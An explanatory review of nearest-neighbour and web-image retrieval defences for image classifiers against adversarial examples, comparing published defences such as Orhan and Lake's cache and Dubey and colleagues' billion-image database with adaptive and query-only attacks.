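White-box attacks succeeded much more easily when the cache used logits as keys instead of softmax probabilities. When a network is confident, its softmax probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image, so the attacker gets hardly any gradient. This comparison alone does not prove gradient masking, because switching to logits also changes which images count as similar.

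The gray-box results are more conclusive. Images made for the bare network fooled this cache very effectively, so adversarial examples existed within the budget. A white-box attacker also has the bare network and could have submitted the same images, so the white-box attack's failure fits the symptoms of masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

Among the other layers, earlier ones gave more gray-box robustness but lower clean accuracy. The white-box attack defeated all these caches even with small perturbations.

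### Features from stylised images

The second network in the table had the same architecture but was trained differently. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photographs and copies repainted in other styles, then further on the photographs alone. Repainting changes an object's texture but keeps its outline, so texture becomes a poor guide to the class. They wanted the network to rely more on overall shape, as people do.

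With this network's features, the cache's clean accuracy rose from 64.1% to 69.5%. Its gray-box accuracy rose from 17.0% to 33.6%, so attacks on the bare network transferred less well to the cache. The new features did not protect the cache from direct attack, and white-box accuracy stayed at 0.1%.

Orhan and Lake credited the network's shape bias, but later work makes that explanation less certain. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concludes that training on stylised images helps against noise, blur and similar damage because it exposes the network to strong variation, and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the premise that standard image networks rely mainly on texture. When the researchers suppressed shape, texture and colour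 separately, they found that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Neither finding concerns caches under adversarial attack, but both suggest that the benefit comes from the training images and may have little to do with shape.

### Natural corruptions

Orhan and Lake also tested the cache on images damaged without an attacker. They used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. The usual score is a model's error on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averaged over all the corruptions, so lower is better.

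The best cache for both networks used final-layer outputs as keys, and it did not change their scores, which stayed at 76.4 for the standard network and 73.5 for the network trained on stylised images. Such a cache finds stored images that received similar predictions, so it usually repeats the network's own answer and was unlikely to change the scores much.

Orhan and Lake attribute the result to the size of the changes. By their measure, even the mildest corruptions had a relative size of about 1, compared with at most 0.1 for their adversarial perturbations. A cache might smooth the classifier's response close to an image, but this does not help when a corruption moves the features far away. They conjecture that the feature extractor itself must learn to handle corrupted images.

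A recent experiment on a different task fits this conjecture. *Robust-GCD* (2026) examines unlabelled CIFAR-100 images from classes without labelled examples, with Gaussian noise added to a quarter of the images. In the features of DINO, a network trained without labels, every noisy image had another noisy image as its nearest neighbour, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the noise affected similarity more than the object did. After training designed to correct this, 57% of the noisy images had a clean image of their own class as nearest neighbour. Orhan and Lake's cache contained only clean photographs, so it could not return noisy neighbours, but a similar shift in the features could still make it return the wrong clean ones.

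### Making the cache smaller

The ImageNet cache stored 2,048 numbers per image and took up about 10.5 gigabytes, and each prediction used every item. A much larger collection needs faster search and less storage. Orhan and Lake first replaced the full weighted average with one over the 50 nearest items. They then compressed the cache, either by merging similar items into clusters or by shortening the keys with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the keys vary most.

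| Cache | Clean | Gray-box |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 64.1% | 17.0% |
| 50 nearest items | 65.6% | 18.1% |
| 50 nearest, a quarter as many items | 62.6% | 15.1% |
| 50 nearest, an eighth as many items | 61.2% | 14.3% |
| 50 nearest, keys a quarter as long | 51.6% | 10.9% |
| 50 nearest, keys an eighth as long | 49.8% | 10.3% |

Fifty neighbours did as well as the whole cache. Their small advantage should not be taken too seriously, since the 2019 version of the paper found a small difference in the other direction. The method of compression matters far more. An eightfold reduction lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points if it merges items and by 15.8 points if it shortens the keys, and gray-box accuracy follows the same pattern. Orhan and Lake therefore recommend storing fewer items with full-length keys. Dubey and colleagues had instead shortened the keys in their web-image database from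 2,048 numbers to 256 so that they could search billions of images.

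## Fifty billion web images as the database

Orhan and Lake's cache held the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, and each image's human-assigned label counted as its vote. Dubey and colleagues wanted a much denser sample of natural images, so they used web photographs that nobody had sorted into ImageNet classes. Their largest database has about 40,000 times as many images as the ImageNet training set. An existing classifier's predictions for these photographs serve as the votes, and the defence needs no retraining, unlike Zhao and Cho's retrieval network.

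### From the input to a prediction

The classifier is a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the main version of the defence, an incoming image goes through five steps:

1. The ResNet-50 processes the image as far as a layer called conv_5_1, near the end of the network. The output is 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers.
2. Averaging each grid leaves 2,048 numbers, and principal component analysis reduces these to 256.
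3. A search finds the 50 stored images whose vectors are closest to this one in Euclidean distance.
4. The system looks up the 1,000 class probabilities of each of the 50 images. The same ResNet-50 computed them in advance, from the stored images themselves.
5. The system takes a weighted average of the 50 sets of probabilities and outputs the class with the highest average.

The vote therefore uses the classifier's predictions for the neighbours and no human labels. Many of the stored photographs have hashtags, but these only help to decide which photographs go into the database. If someone has tagged a picture of a sofa as a golden retriever, the classifier will probably still recognise a sofa, and the vote will use that prediction. Wrong hashtags therefore do little harm, but the classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs carry over into the defence.

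The vote excludes the classifier's prediction for the incoming image. But to find the neighbours, the search still passes that image through most of the layers of the network that the attacker has targeted.

### How much each neighbour counts

If neighbour $k$ has class probabilities $s_k$ and weight $w_k$, the final average is

$$p=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k}$$

Dubey and colleagues tested three kinds of weight. Uniform weighting gives every neighbour the same share:

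$$w=\frac{1}{K}$$

Entropy weighting measures how far a neighbour's prediction is from an even spread over all $C$ classes:

$$w=\Big|\log C+\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c\log s_c\Big|$$

Diversity weighting compares the highest probability, $\hat s_1$, with each of the next $M$ probabilities in descending order:

$$w=\sum_{m=2}^{M+1}(\hat s_1-\hat s_m)^P$$

They set $M=20$ and $P=3$ after trying several values. The table gives both confidence weights for four possible neighbours, calculated with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and natural logarithms.

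| The classifier's prediction for the neighbour | Entropy weight | Diversity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of one class | 6.91 | 20 |
| Split evenly between two classes | 6.21 | 2.38 |
| Split evenly among ten classes | 4.61 | 0.011 |
| Split evenly among all 1,000 classes | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give zero weight to a neighbour whose prediction carries no information, but they differ on partly uncertain predictions. A neighbour whose prediction is split between two classes gets 90% of the weight of a fully confident one under the entropy formula, but 12% under the diversity formula.

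The choice of weighting can change the result. Suppose the classifier is certain that one neighbour is a cat, and splits three others evenly between dog and fox, dog and wolf, and dog and coyote. Uniform weighting gives dog an average of 0.38 and cat 0.25. Entropy weighting gives similar averages, 0.36 for dog and 0.27 for cat. With diversity weighting, cat wins by 0.74 to 0.13. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the classifier's confidence is justified.

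Entropy and diversity weights usually gave higher accuracy than uniform weights on the web databases. With 50 billion unselected images, accuracy on unaltered test images was 63.2% with uniform weights, 64.4% with entropy weights and 67.6% with diversity weights. With one billion images selected by hashtag, it was 65.9%, 66.4% and 68.1%. With the ImageNet training set, the three results were within 0.3 points of each other. Such a small difference would be expected if the weights work mainly by suppressing irrelevant images, because every ImageNet photograph belongs to one of the classes and the classifier has already trained on it.

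Dubey and colleagues also tried letting each neighbour vote only for its most probable class. With diversity weights, this lowered accuracy on both web databases, for example from 46.2% to 43.7% in the gray-box test on the selected billion. The full set of probabilities therefore contains useful information, such as a neighbour's second most likely class. With uniform weights, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but only slightly.

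### Accuracy when the attacker ignores the search

The main tests use ten steps of PGD with a perturbation ratio of 0.06. In the gray-box test, the attacker builds the adversarial examples against the same ResNet-50 that the defence uses. In the black-box test, the attacker uses ResNet-18 instead. Neither attacker knows about the search, and one who does can do considerably more damage. The table gives the results with $K=50$ and diversity weights, along with those for three defences from Guo and colleagues.

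| Defence | Clean | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1 billion web images, selected by hashtag | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion web images, unselected | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| YFCC-100M (100 million Flickr images) | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet training set (1.28 million images) | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Crop ensemble | 65.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% |
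| Total variation minimisation | 63.5% | 33.8% | 59.7% |
| Image quilting | 41.4% | 37.9% | 61.8% |

With the selected billion images, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and recovers 42 points in the gray-box test. The neighbours of most altered images evidently still belong to the right class, or at least to classes that the classifier often gets right.

The two attacks are almost equally effective against the undefended network, but the defence does 12.5 points better in the black-box test. This is probably because the gray-box attack works through the same layers that produce the search vector. Perturbations made for ResNet-18 also fool the ResNet-50's final layers, but seem to disturb its intermediate features less. Dubey and colleagues suggest making the search network less similar to the classifier in future versions, which fits this explanation.

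In Orhan and Lake's black-box test, the undefended network was still 67.8% accurate, compared with 4.6% here. Their attack aimed for a particular wrong class, while any error counts as a success in this one, and a perturbation that pushes one network towards a chosen class often fails to push another towards it.

The poor clean accuracy with the ImageNet training set may be due more to the short vectors than to the number of images. Orhan and Lake's ImageNet cache had a clean accuracy of 49.8% after the same reduction from 2,048 numbers to 256, close to the 47.1% here. With full-length vectors, ImageNet might have come much closer to the web databases on unaltered images. Dubey and colleagues did not test this, so their comparison shows how much web images help when the vectors are short.

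### Why the largest database did not do best

The 50-billion-image database scored lower than the one-billion-image database in every column, by 0.5 points on clean images, 3.5 in the gray-box test and 9.6 in the black-box test. The extra images may not have caused the drop, because the databases also use different features and only the smaller one consists of images selected by hashtag.

Storing features for 50 billion images is a problem, so Dubey and colleagues used a more compact format from *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018). It uses a method called R-MAC, which records the strongest response in each of several fixed regions instead of averaging over the whole image. The format also shortens the vector and stores the numbers less precisely. Mahajan and colleagues had used such features to find copies of test images among 3.5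 billion Instagram photographs, and they chose R-MAC because it still recognises a picture after cropping. Features that are good at finding copies may be less good at finding other objects of the same class.

Results for other databases do not isolate the effect of size either, even where the features are the same. YFCC-100M has 78 times as many images as the ImageNet training set, or 6.3 doublings, but using it raises gray-box accuracy by only 2.3 points, about 0.4 per doubling. Going from YFCC-100M to the selected billion takes 3.3 doublings and adds 15.3 points, about 4.6 per doubling. The choice of images must therefore matter as well as their number.

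### Database size and selection

In a separate experiment, Dubey and colleagues varied only the size of the database, using hashtag-selected sets of up to a billion images and the same features for all of them. Each doubling of the database raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of percentage points, both for clean images and for several perturbation sizes. They saw similar trends with FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They plotted the results but did not state the gain per doubling.

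A constant gain per doubling means that each further point requires more images than the one before. If adding a million images to a database of one million gains two points, the same gain from a starting size of 500 million takes another 500 million. The constant gain still supports the argument for a large database, since a denser sample is more likely to contain a close match for any given photograph.

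The trend must end somewhere, because the ResNet-50 that classifies the neighbours is only 76.1% accurate. It may already have weakened before 50 billion. One to 50 billion is 5.6 doublings, so even one point per doubling would have added 5.6 points, more than hashtag selection added in any of the tests. Yet the 50-billion database did worse. Either the compact features lowered accuracy by several points or the gain per doubling had shrunk, and no experiment in the paper separates the two explanations. Mahajan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks on Instagram images. Accuracy rose steadily with each multiplication of the training set, then more slowly between one and 3.5 billion images. This is only weak evidence, because training on images is a different task from searching them.

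Selecting images by hashtag improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points over a random sample of the same size. The roughly 1,500 hashtags come from the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and their synonyms in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. An image qualifies if it has at least one of these hashtags. The selected images are more likely to show an ImageNet object, so fewer of the 50 votes come from irrelevant images.

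Selection also limits the size of the database. Mahajan and colleagues found at most 940 million images for their 1,500 hashtags. The "one billion" selected images were therefore probably nearly all that were available at the time, and a selected database of 50 billion was not possible.

Some test images may have had copies in the databases. Mahajan and colleagues found copies of 150 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 0.3%, in their 3.5 billion photographs. An unaltered copy would be an ideal neighbour for an altered image, but it supplies only one of 50 votes, so copies should have a negligible effect on the one-billion results. A larger share of the test images could have copies among the 50 billion images.

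### The number of neighbours and the choice of layer

Accuracy rose with the number of neighbours and levelled off at about $K=50$ for databases of both 100 million and one billion images. More neighbours make the average less dependent on any one stray image. In a dense database, the fiftieth neighbour may still be close enough to show the same kind of object, which is less likely in a small one.

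Dubey and colleagues also compared four layers of the ResNet-50 as sources of search vectors, using the selected billion images. Vectors from later layers generally gave higher accuracy, while vectors from earlier layers lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew, which matches the pattern in DkNN. A search using early layers relies on colours and edges, so it may return a brown horse on grass for a photograph of a brown dog on grass.

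Part of the accuracy gap may come from compression. Early layers produce larger outputs, and all of them had to fit into 256 numbers:

| Layer | Numbers after pooling | Numbers stored | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv_2_3 | 12,544 | 256 | 49-fold |
| conv_3_4 | 25,088 | 256 | 98-fold |
| conv_4_6 | 16,384 | 256 | 64-fold |
| conv_5_1 | 2,048 | 256 | 8-fold |

The early layers lost far more than conv_5_1, and the experiment does not show how well they would have done with longer vectors. Dubey and colleagues chose conv_5_1 for their other tests because it was more accurate, and left combinations of layers to future work.

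### Storage and search

Dubey and colleagues state that a search takes milliseconds, but they give no figures for storage or hardware in the paper or its supplement. If each number takes four bytes, a 256-number vector takes 1,024 bytes, so one billion vectors would need about 1 terabyte and 50 billion would need about 51 terabytes.

Mahajan and colleagues compressed their index of 3.5 billion images by cutting each vector of 256 numbers into 32 pieces of eight numbers each. For each piece, they stored only the position of the most similar entry in a list of 256 typical pieces, which fits into one byte. An image then takes 32 bytes instead of 1,024. Codes of the same length for the 50-billion-image database would occupy 1.6 terabytes, plus 0.4 terabytes for eight-byte image IDs.

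The stored predictions could take up far more space than the vectors. At four bytes each, 1,000 probabilities take 4,000 bytes per image, or 200 terabytes for 50 billion images. A practical system could keep only the highest probabilities, since the diversity weight depends on just the top 21. Dubey and colleagues say only that they stored theirs in a key-value map, a table that returns the entry for a given image.

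For the search they used Faiss, an open-source library. *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2017) describes how Faiss works on graphics processors. The library first sorts the stored vectors into clusters. The number of clusters is typically about the square root of the number of vectors, so a billion vectors would form about 32,000 clusters of about 32,000 vectors each. The search compares the input with the cluster centres and then examines only the vectors in the closest clusters. If it searches ten clusters, it examines about 320,000 vectors instead of a billion.

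Johnson and colleagues linked each of one billion vectors to its nearest neighbours in under 12 hours on four graphics processors, or less than 0.05 milliseconds per search, although large batches are more efficient than single queries. Building the index takes much more computation than searching it, because every stored image has to pass through the ResNet-50 once. A new classifier would also require new predictions for the whole database.

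The faster search misses some neighbours. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a later account of the software, describes a three-way trade-off between speed, memory and accuracy, where accuracy means agreement with an exact search. Dubey and colleagues do not report how often their search found the true nearest neighbours. Stronger compression usually causes more misses, which may be another reason for the weaker results with 50 billion images. Size alone is no longer much of an obstacle, since Douze and colleagues discuss indexes with around a trillion vectors.

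### Comparison with defences that alter the image

The crop ensemble of Guo and colleagues needs no database. It cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from the image, enlarges them to full size and averages the classifier's predictions for them. In the gray-box test it reaches 45.6%, 0.6 points below the defence with a billion web images. The web-image defence leads by more on clean images, at 68.1% against 65.2%, and in the black-box test, where it is 7.5 points ahead.

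Image quilting, which rebuilds the image from stored patches, is also a nearest-neighbour method. It compares patches pixel by pixel, using a database of a million patches, each five pixels square. Quilting has the highest black-box accuracy in the table, 61.8%, but its clean accuracy is only 41.4%, and a defence should not recognise attacked images more often than unaltered ones.

The two figures probably come from different networks. In their first gray-box test, Guo and colleagues used an ordinary network that had not been trained on quilted images. For their black-box tests they retrained the network on quilted images, which gave a clean accuracy of 70.1%. If the table mixes the two set-ups, quilting with retraining beats the web-image defence on both clean and black-box images. Mixing them would also explain the jump for total variation minimisation, from 33.8% to 59.7%. The web-image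 defence still has the advantage of working with an existing classifier.

Some other results in the same comparison are also hard to interpret:

- **Adversarial logit pairing** has a gray-box accuracy of 27.9%. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported exactly this figure for white-box attacks aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a different limit on the perturbation. If Dubey and colleagues copied it, it does not belong beside the other gray-box results.
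- **Ensemble adversarial training**, which trains a network on adversarial examples made for several other networks, has a black-box accuracy of 5.1%. Guo and colleagues had measured 5.07% when they attacked the trained network directly. In the black-box tests of Kannan and colleagues, this defence kept 47.1% under their strongest attack.
- **Zhao and Cho's retrieval network** has a gray-box accuracy of 25.9%, but it used a ResNet-18, while the web-image defence had the larger ResNet-50.

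Dubey and colleagues conclude that their defence is at least as effective as the alternatives, and slightly better than the best of them in the gray-box test. The crop ensemble result supports this by a narrow margin. But all these figures are for attackers who ignore the defence. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated the three image-altering defences with attacks that needed a perturbation ratio of only 0.01, a sixth of the ratio used here.

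### Errors between similar classes

ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and the tests count any wrong class as a success for the attacker. Dubey and colleagues looked at the neighbours of altered images and found that even wrong predictions for these images were usually close in meaning to the right answer. A typical error labelled a golden retriever as a labrador. They argue that accuracy therefore exaggerates the attacker's success. Someone trying to get an objectionable picture past a filter gains nothing if the system mistakes it for a slightly different objectionable picture.

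They consider an attack aimed at a randomly chosen class more realistic, because that class is usually unrelated to the original. Kannan and colleagues had already reported only such targeted attacks on ImageNet, for the same reason. Athalye and colleagues agree that confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not mean much, but point out that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. A defence that claims to preserve the correct class should resist them.

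How much the argument matters depends on the application. A content filter may need only broad categories, while a system that identifies edible mushrooms must distinguish similar species. When broad categories are enough, the system can add up the averaged probabilities within each category before choosing one. For example, if the averages are 0.30 for labrador, 0.25 for golden retriever and 0.35 for sofa, the system outputs "sofa" without this step, but adding up the dog classes gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.55.

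Dubey and colleagues did not count how many errors were of this kind, measure accuracy on broader categories or run the targeted attack that they recommend. They also did not check whether making the same allowance for the other defences would improve their results. An untargeted attack often produces the wrong label that requires the smallest change to the image, so a golden retriever may well be misclassified as a labrador whether or not the defence uses a database.

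## What happens when the attacker knows the web-image defence

The accuracies reported so far for the web-image defence were measured against attackers who ignored the search. Dubey and colleagues also tested attackers who know about it. These attackers have the ResNet-50, the feature extractor $g$ and an image database, which they search to simulate the defence. The database may be the defender's, a part of it or a different collection. Dubey and colleagues designed two such attacks, which both look up the image's 50 nearest neighbours in the attacker's database and then alter the image in ten PGD-like steps.

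### An attack on the neighbours' predictions

The first attack adds a term for the neighbours to ordinary PGD:

$$x^{*}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big[\nabla_x L(h(x),y)+\gamma\sum_{x'}\nabla_{x'}L(h(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct class, $x'$ runs over the 50 neighbours, and $\gamma=0.05$. The first gradient is over the pixels of the input $x$, as usual. The second is over the pixels of each neighbour $x'$, because a stored image does not depend on the input and its gradient over $x$ would be zero. The second term therefore gives the direction in which changing the neighbours would make the classifier misclassify them. The attack applies that change to the input.

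This attacks the vote only indirectly. The defence uses predictions that the classifier made in advance for the unaltered neighbours, which no change to $x$ can affect. The attack can succeed only if it changes which images the search returns, and nothing in the formula optimises for that. The extra term is also weakest for the neighbours that the defence weights most, which are those the classifier is confident about. If the classifier is almost certain that a neighbour belongs to class $y$, the gradient of the loss for that neighbour is close to zero. Because the attack picks its neighbours once and leaves them unaltered, the term contributes the same direction at every step.

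### An attack on the search features

The second attack targets the search directly. The paper prints its rule as

$$x^{*}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big[\sum_{x'}\nabla_{x'}\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The gradient is again taken with respect to $x'$, which in simple cases reverses the attack. Suppose each image is a single number, $g$ leaves it unchanged, and $x=0$ has one neighbour at $x'=1$. The gradient of $(x'-x)^2$ with respect to $x'$ is 2, so the rule increases $x$ and moves it towards its neighbour, whereas the gradient with respect to $x$ is −2 and would move it away. The same reversal occurs for every linear extractor. The attack is meant to disrupt the search, so the printed $x'$ is probably a mistake for $x$.

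With the gradient over $x$, the sum simplifies to

$$2K\,J^\top\big(g(x)-\bar g\big)$$

where $K=50$, $J$ is the table of derivatives of $g$ at $x$, and $\bar g$ is the average of the neighbours' feature vectors. The attack pushes the input's features away from that average. Neither the right class nor a wrong one appears in the formula, so the outcome depends on which images lie in the direction of the push. A photograph of a golden retriever on grass might leave its old neighbours and end up among golden retrievers on a beach. All 50 neighbours would then be new, but the vote would be the same.

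An attacker could avoid this by choosing a wrong class and pulling the image towards stored examples of that class. Nobody ran this kind of attack on Zhao and Cho's network. Dubey and colleagues did not try it on their own system either, so their white-box results may overstate its robustness. Defenders often miss stronger attacks on their own systems. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

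### The attacker's database

In the white-box test, the attacker had the defender's database of one billion selected images. Dubey and colleagues reported the accuracies as curves and concluded that the defence provides only limited robustness against attackers who know about it. Elsewhere, they say that it breaks in this setting.

Two further experiments gave the attacker less. Both used the feature attack against a defence with 500 million selected images:

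- **Size.** The attacker received random subsets of the defender's database. The defence became less accurate as the subsets grew.
- **Overlap.** The attacker always had 500 million images, but the share that also appeared in the defender's database varied. Accuracy fell rapidly as this share grew, and the defence remained effective when it was small.

The first experiment varies size and overlap together, since a subset of 50 million images is also a tenth of the defender's database. The second experiment separates the two factors and shows that a large database alone does not make this attack strong.

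That result is a little surprising, because the feature attack uses the neighbours only through their average vector, and two samples of 500 million similar photographs should often give similar averages. If the exact images matter so much, the attack probably depends on details of individual neighbours. An attack aimed at the general region of a wrong class might depend on them much less. The overlap experiment shows that a secret database weakens this attack, but the result may not carry over to others.

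### Searching for the smallest successful change

Sitawarin and Wagner published a stronger attack in 2020. It looks for the shortest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the outcome of a nearest-neighbour vote:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big\{w_i\big(\|\tilde x_i-(x+\delta)\|_2^2-\eta^2\big)+\Delta,\;0\Big\}+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The stored images $\tilde x_i$ are called guide samples. As in the 2019 attack, $w_i$ is 1 for a wrong-class guide sample and −1 for a right-class one. The threshold $\eta$ is the distance from the altered image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The tiny constant $\Delta$ prevents ties. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, a search over $c$ balances success against the length of the perturbation.

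The maximum with zero is a hinge loss, so a guide stops contributing once it is on the attacker's preferred side of the threshold. For example, with $\eta=2$ and ignoring $\Delta$, a wrong-class guide at distance 3 adds $9-4=5$ to the sum, while one at distance 1.9 adds nothing because it already has a vote. A right-class guide at distance 1.5 adds $4-2.25=1.75$, and one at 2.5 adds nothing.

The sigmoid in the 2019 attack is almost flat far from the threshold, so a distant guide would hardly influence the search. The hinge lets distant guides still have an effect, and it also avoids the numerical overflow that the sigmoid can cause with Euclidean distances.

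The attack differs from its predecessor in three other ways:

- **Guides from both sides.** Half the guides are the nearest images from a single wrong class, and the other half are the nearest images from the right class. For a plain vote with $k=5$, the attack starts with three of each.
- **A moving target.** As the image changes, so does the distance to its $k$-th neighbour, and right-class images that were once far away may come close. The attack therefore recomputes the threshold and the guides at regular intervals, every 20 steps in the tests on plain k-NN.
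- **Several starting points.** The attack runs once from the original image, with a little noise, and then again from each of the nearest wrong-class images. Those later runs begin with an image that the system already misclassifies, so they only have to bring it closer to the original.

For small databases the exact minimum is known, so the attack can be checked against it. On MNIST threes and fives with $k=1$, the shortest successful perturbations have an average length of 2.48. The new attack found an average of 2.75, 11% above the minimum, and the 2019 attack found 3.43, 39% above it. Lengths from either attack are therefore upper limits on the perturbation a system tolerates.

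The attack also applies to the web-image scheme, because every step from pixels to search vector is differentiable. The only change is that the attacker measures distance after feature extraction and compression.

### The MNIST comparison

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt several nearest-neighbour defences on MNIST and attacked the first 100 test digits that each system classified correctly. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two networks that had no nearest-neighbour search, and both versions of their own attack on the rest. The attacker had the training set and every network parameter. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the successful perturbations, so higher values are better for the defender.

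| System | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 98.8% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Web-image scheme | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 | – |
| Vote at the last hidden layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |
| DkNN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| Plain k-NN on pixels | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 | – |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | – | – | 2.83 |
| Last-layer vote, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 | – |
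| Web-image scheme, adversarially trained | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |
| DkNN, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |

Under the 2019 attack, the web-image scheme seemed to tolerate changes 44% larger than the undefended network did. Under the 2020 attack, it tolerated changes 10% smaller than the undefended network did, with an RMS of about 11.5/255. No other system in the table lost as large a share of its apparent robustness when the attack improved. The 10% gap doesn't prove that the search reduces robustness, because the two systems' figures came from different attacks.

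Plain k-NN on pixels did better than all three searches that used an ordinary network's features, but its clean accuracy was about two percentage points lower. This fits the earlier measurements of how strongly such networks amplify small changes.

Dubey and colleagues had suggested adversarially training the networks in their system as future work. On MNIST, this nearly doubled the perturbation that the web-image scheme tolerated, from 1.26 to 2.40. But the adversarially trained network tolerated 2.83 without any search, so adding a search made it easier to fool. The search also raised clean accuracy in all three cases, most for the last-layer vote, from 96.5% to 98.7%. A defender might accept less robustness for this gain in accuracy, even though the method was meant to add robustness.

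The test gives little evidence of how the scheme would perform at its intended scale. Its database was the 60,000 digits of the MNIST training set, which cannot show what a billion web photographs might add. The test also used 64-number search vectors drawn from three layers together and weighted all 50 neighbours equally, whereas the main ImageNet version used one layer, 256 numbers and confidence weights. Sitawarin and Wagner state that they cannot conclude that the scheme will fail on ImageNet, and that it is hard to know whether it improves robustness there. They also give their search over settings such as the layer and $k$ as a reason for caution, although the printed sentence describes that search as careful and the argument makes sense only if it was not.

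### Whether a secret database protects

Dubey and colleagues defend the method mainly on practical grounds. They concede that keeping the images secret fails against a true white-box attacker, but consider it realistic that an attacker would know the method without having the exact images. Obtaining the same hundreds of millions of photographs would be difficult, and the defender could make it harder by choosing at random which ones to store.

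An attacker could collect the images without stealing them, because they were public posts on a social media site. Mahajan and colleagues had found at most 940 million images for the hashtags used in the selection. If the attacker and defender each drew 500 million at random from that pool, they would share about 53% of their images on average. An attacker who collected the whole pool would have every image in the defence. Selecting by hashtag makes the defence more accurate, but it shrinks the pool from which the defender can draw a secret database.

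An attacker could store a copy of the database fairly easily, since 500 million search vectors take up only about half a terabyte. Downloading the photographs would be harder, because a site can limit how quickly outsiders collect images and the pool changes as users add and delete posts. The attacker may therefore be unable to copy the database exactly, even if they can collect many of the same images.

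#### Attacks through a public feature extractor

An attacker may not need the defender's database. The web-image defence searches with features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and networks of this kind are easy to download. To make a photograph of a dog pass as a sofa, an attacker could collect a few hundred pictures of sofas, compute their feature vectors and alter the dog photograph until its vector lies among them. The defender's database almost certainly has its own sofas in that region, because it is a dense sample of ordinary photographs. This density helps against attacks that ignore the search, but it also gives an attacker plenty of stored images to aim at in every wrong class.

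A simpler version needs no images besides the original. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method, the Opposite Direction Feature Attack, which pushes an image's features in the direction opposite to its original feature vector. It resembles the feature attack of Dubey and colleagues but uses the image's own vector in place of its neighbours'. Both attacks have the weakness that they don't target a particular class.

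The defender can keep the extractor secret or train a new one. The attacker must then rely on a substitute, as researchers have done in attacks on pretrained encoders. The web-image defence did better against images made for a different network than against images made for its own, which is some evidence that forcing the attacker to use a substitute helps the defender. But neither set of images targeted the search, so the benefit could be larger or smaller against an attack that does.

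#### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker who can submit images and see the answers can treat the search, the database and the vote as one unknown system. The Boundary attack works this way, but Dubey and colleagues did not run it or any other attack of this type.

Li and colleagues ran a more detailed test by attacking a commercial image search system, which returns a ranked list of similar images without labels or similarity scores. The attacker tries to change the query image slightly so that none of the original top $K$ results remains in the new top $K$.

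Counting how many old results remain is a crude guide, because small changes often leave the count the same. The attack therefore gives higher positions more weight. The result at position $i$ has the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(2^{K-j}-1\big)}$$

For each original result still in the list, the attack multiplies the weights of its old and new positions, then adds up the products. With $K=4$, the weights are 7/11, 3/11, 1/11 and 0. If the list A, B, C, D is unchanged, the total is 59/121, or 0.49. If the list becomes B, E, A, F, then A contributes 7/11 × 1/11 and B contributes 3/11 × 7/11, and the total falls to 0.23. The attacker can see this progress even though two of the four original results remain.

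The attacker first trains a substitute network on the system's search results to help choose which directions to try. Submitting one arbitrary image returns a ranked list of up to 1,000 results. The attacker submits ten of these, then ten results from each new list, and repeats this once more, which takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. Each list shows which of two images the system ranks closer to a third, and the substitute learns to reproduce these comparisons. The attack then takes a direction from the substitute's gradient, uses a query to check whether a step that way lowers the total, and moves accordingly. If the total stays the same, the next test step is twice as large, which helps the attack cross flat areas where a gradient would be zero.

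Li and colleagues tested the method with at most 200 queries per image and no pixel value changed by more than 0.05 (12.75/255). The table shows how often the method replaced all of the top 16 results, and how often the first result was from the right class before and after the attack.

| Test images | Success | Average queries | First result right, before | First result right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
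| Birds | 69% | 93 | 61% | 16% |
| Products for sale | 90% | 35 | 72% | 2% |
| Clothes | 92% | 35 | 64% | 1% |

The attack succeeded on 98% of 1,000 ImageNet images against Bing Visual Search, a commercial service whose index the attackers did not know. It took 33 queries on average.

A public network worked almost as well as the trained substitute. In a variant that gave every position equal weight, the attack succeeded on 81% of the product images with directions from an ordinary ImageNet network, 84% with directions from the substitute, and 48% with random directions. Different networks evidently learn features similar enough that the attacker doesn't need the defender's features.

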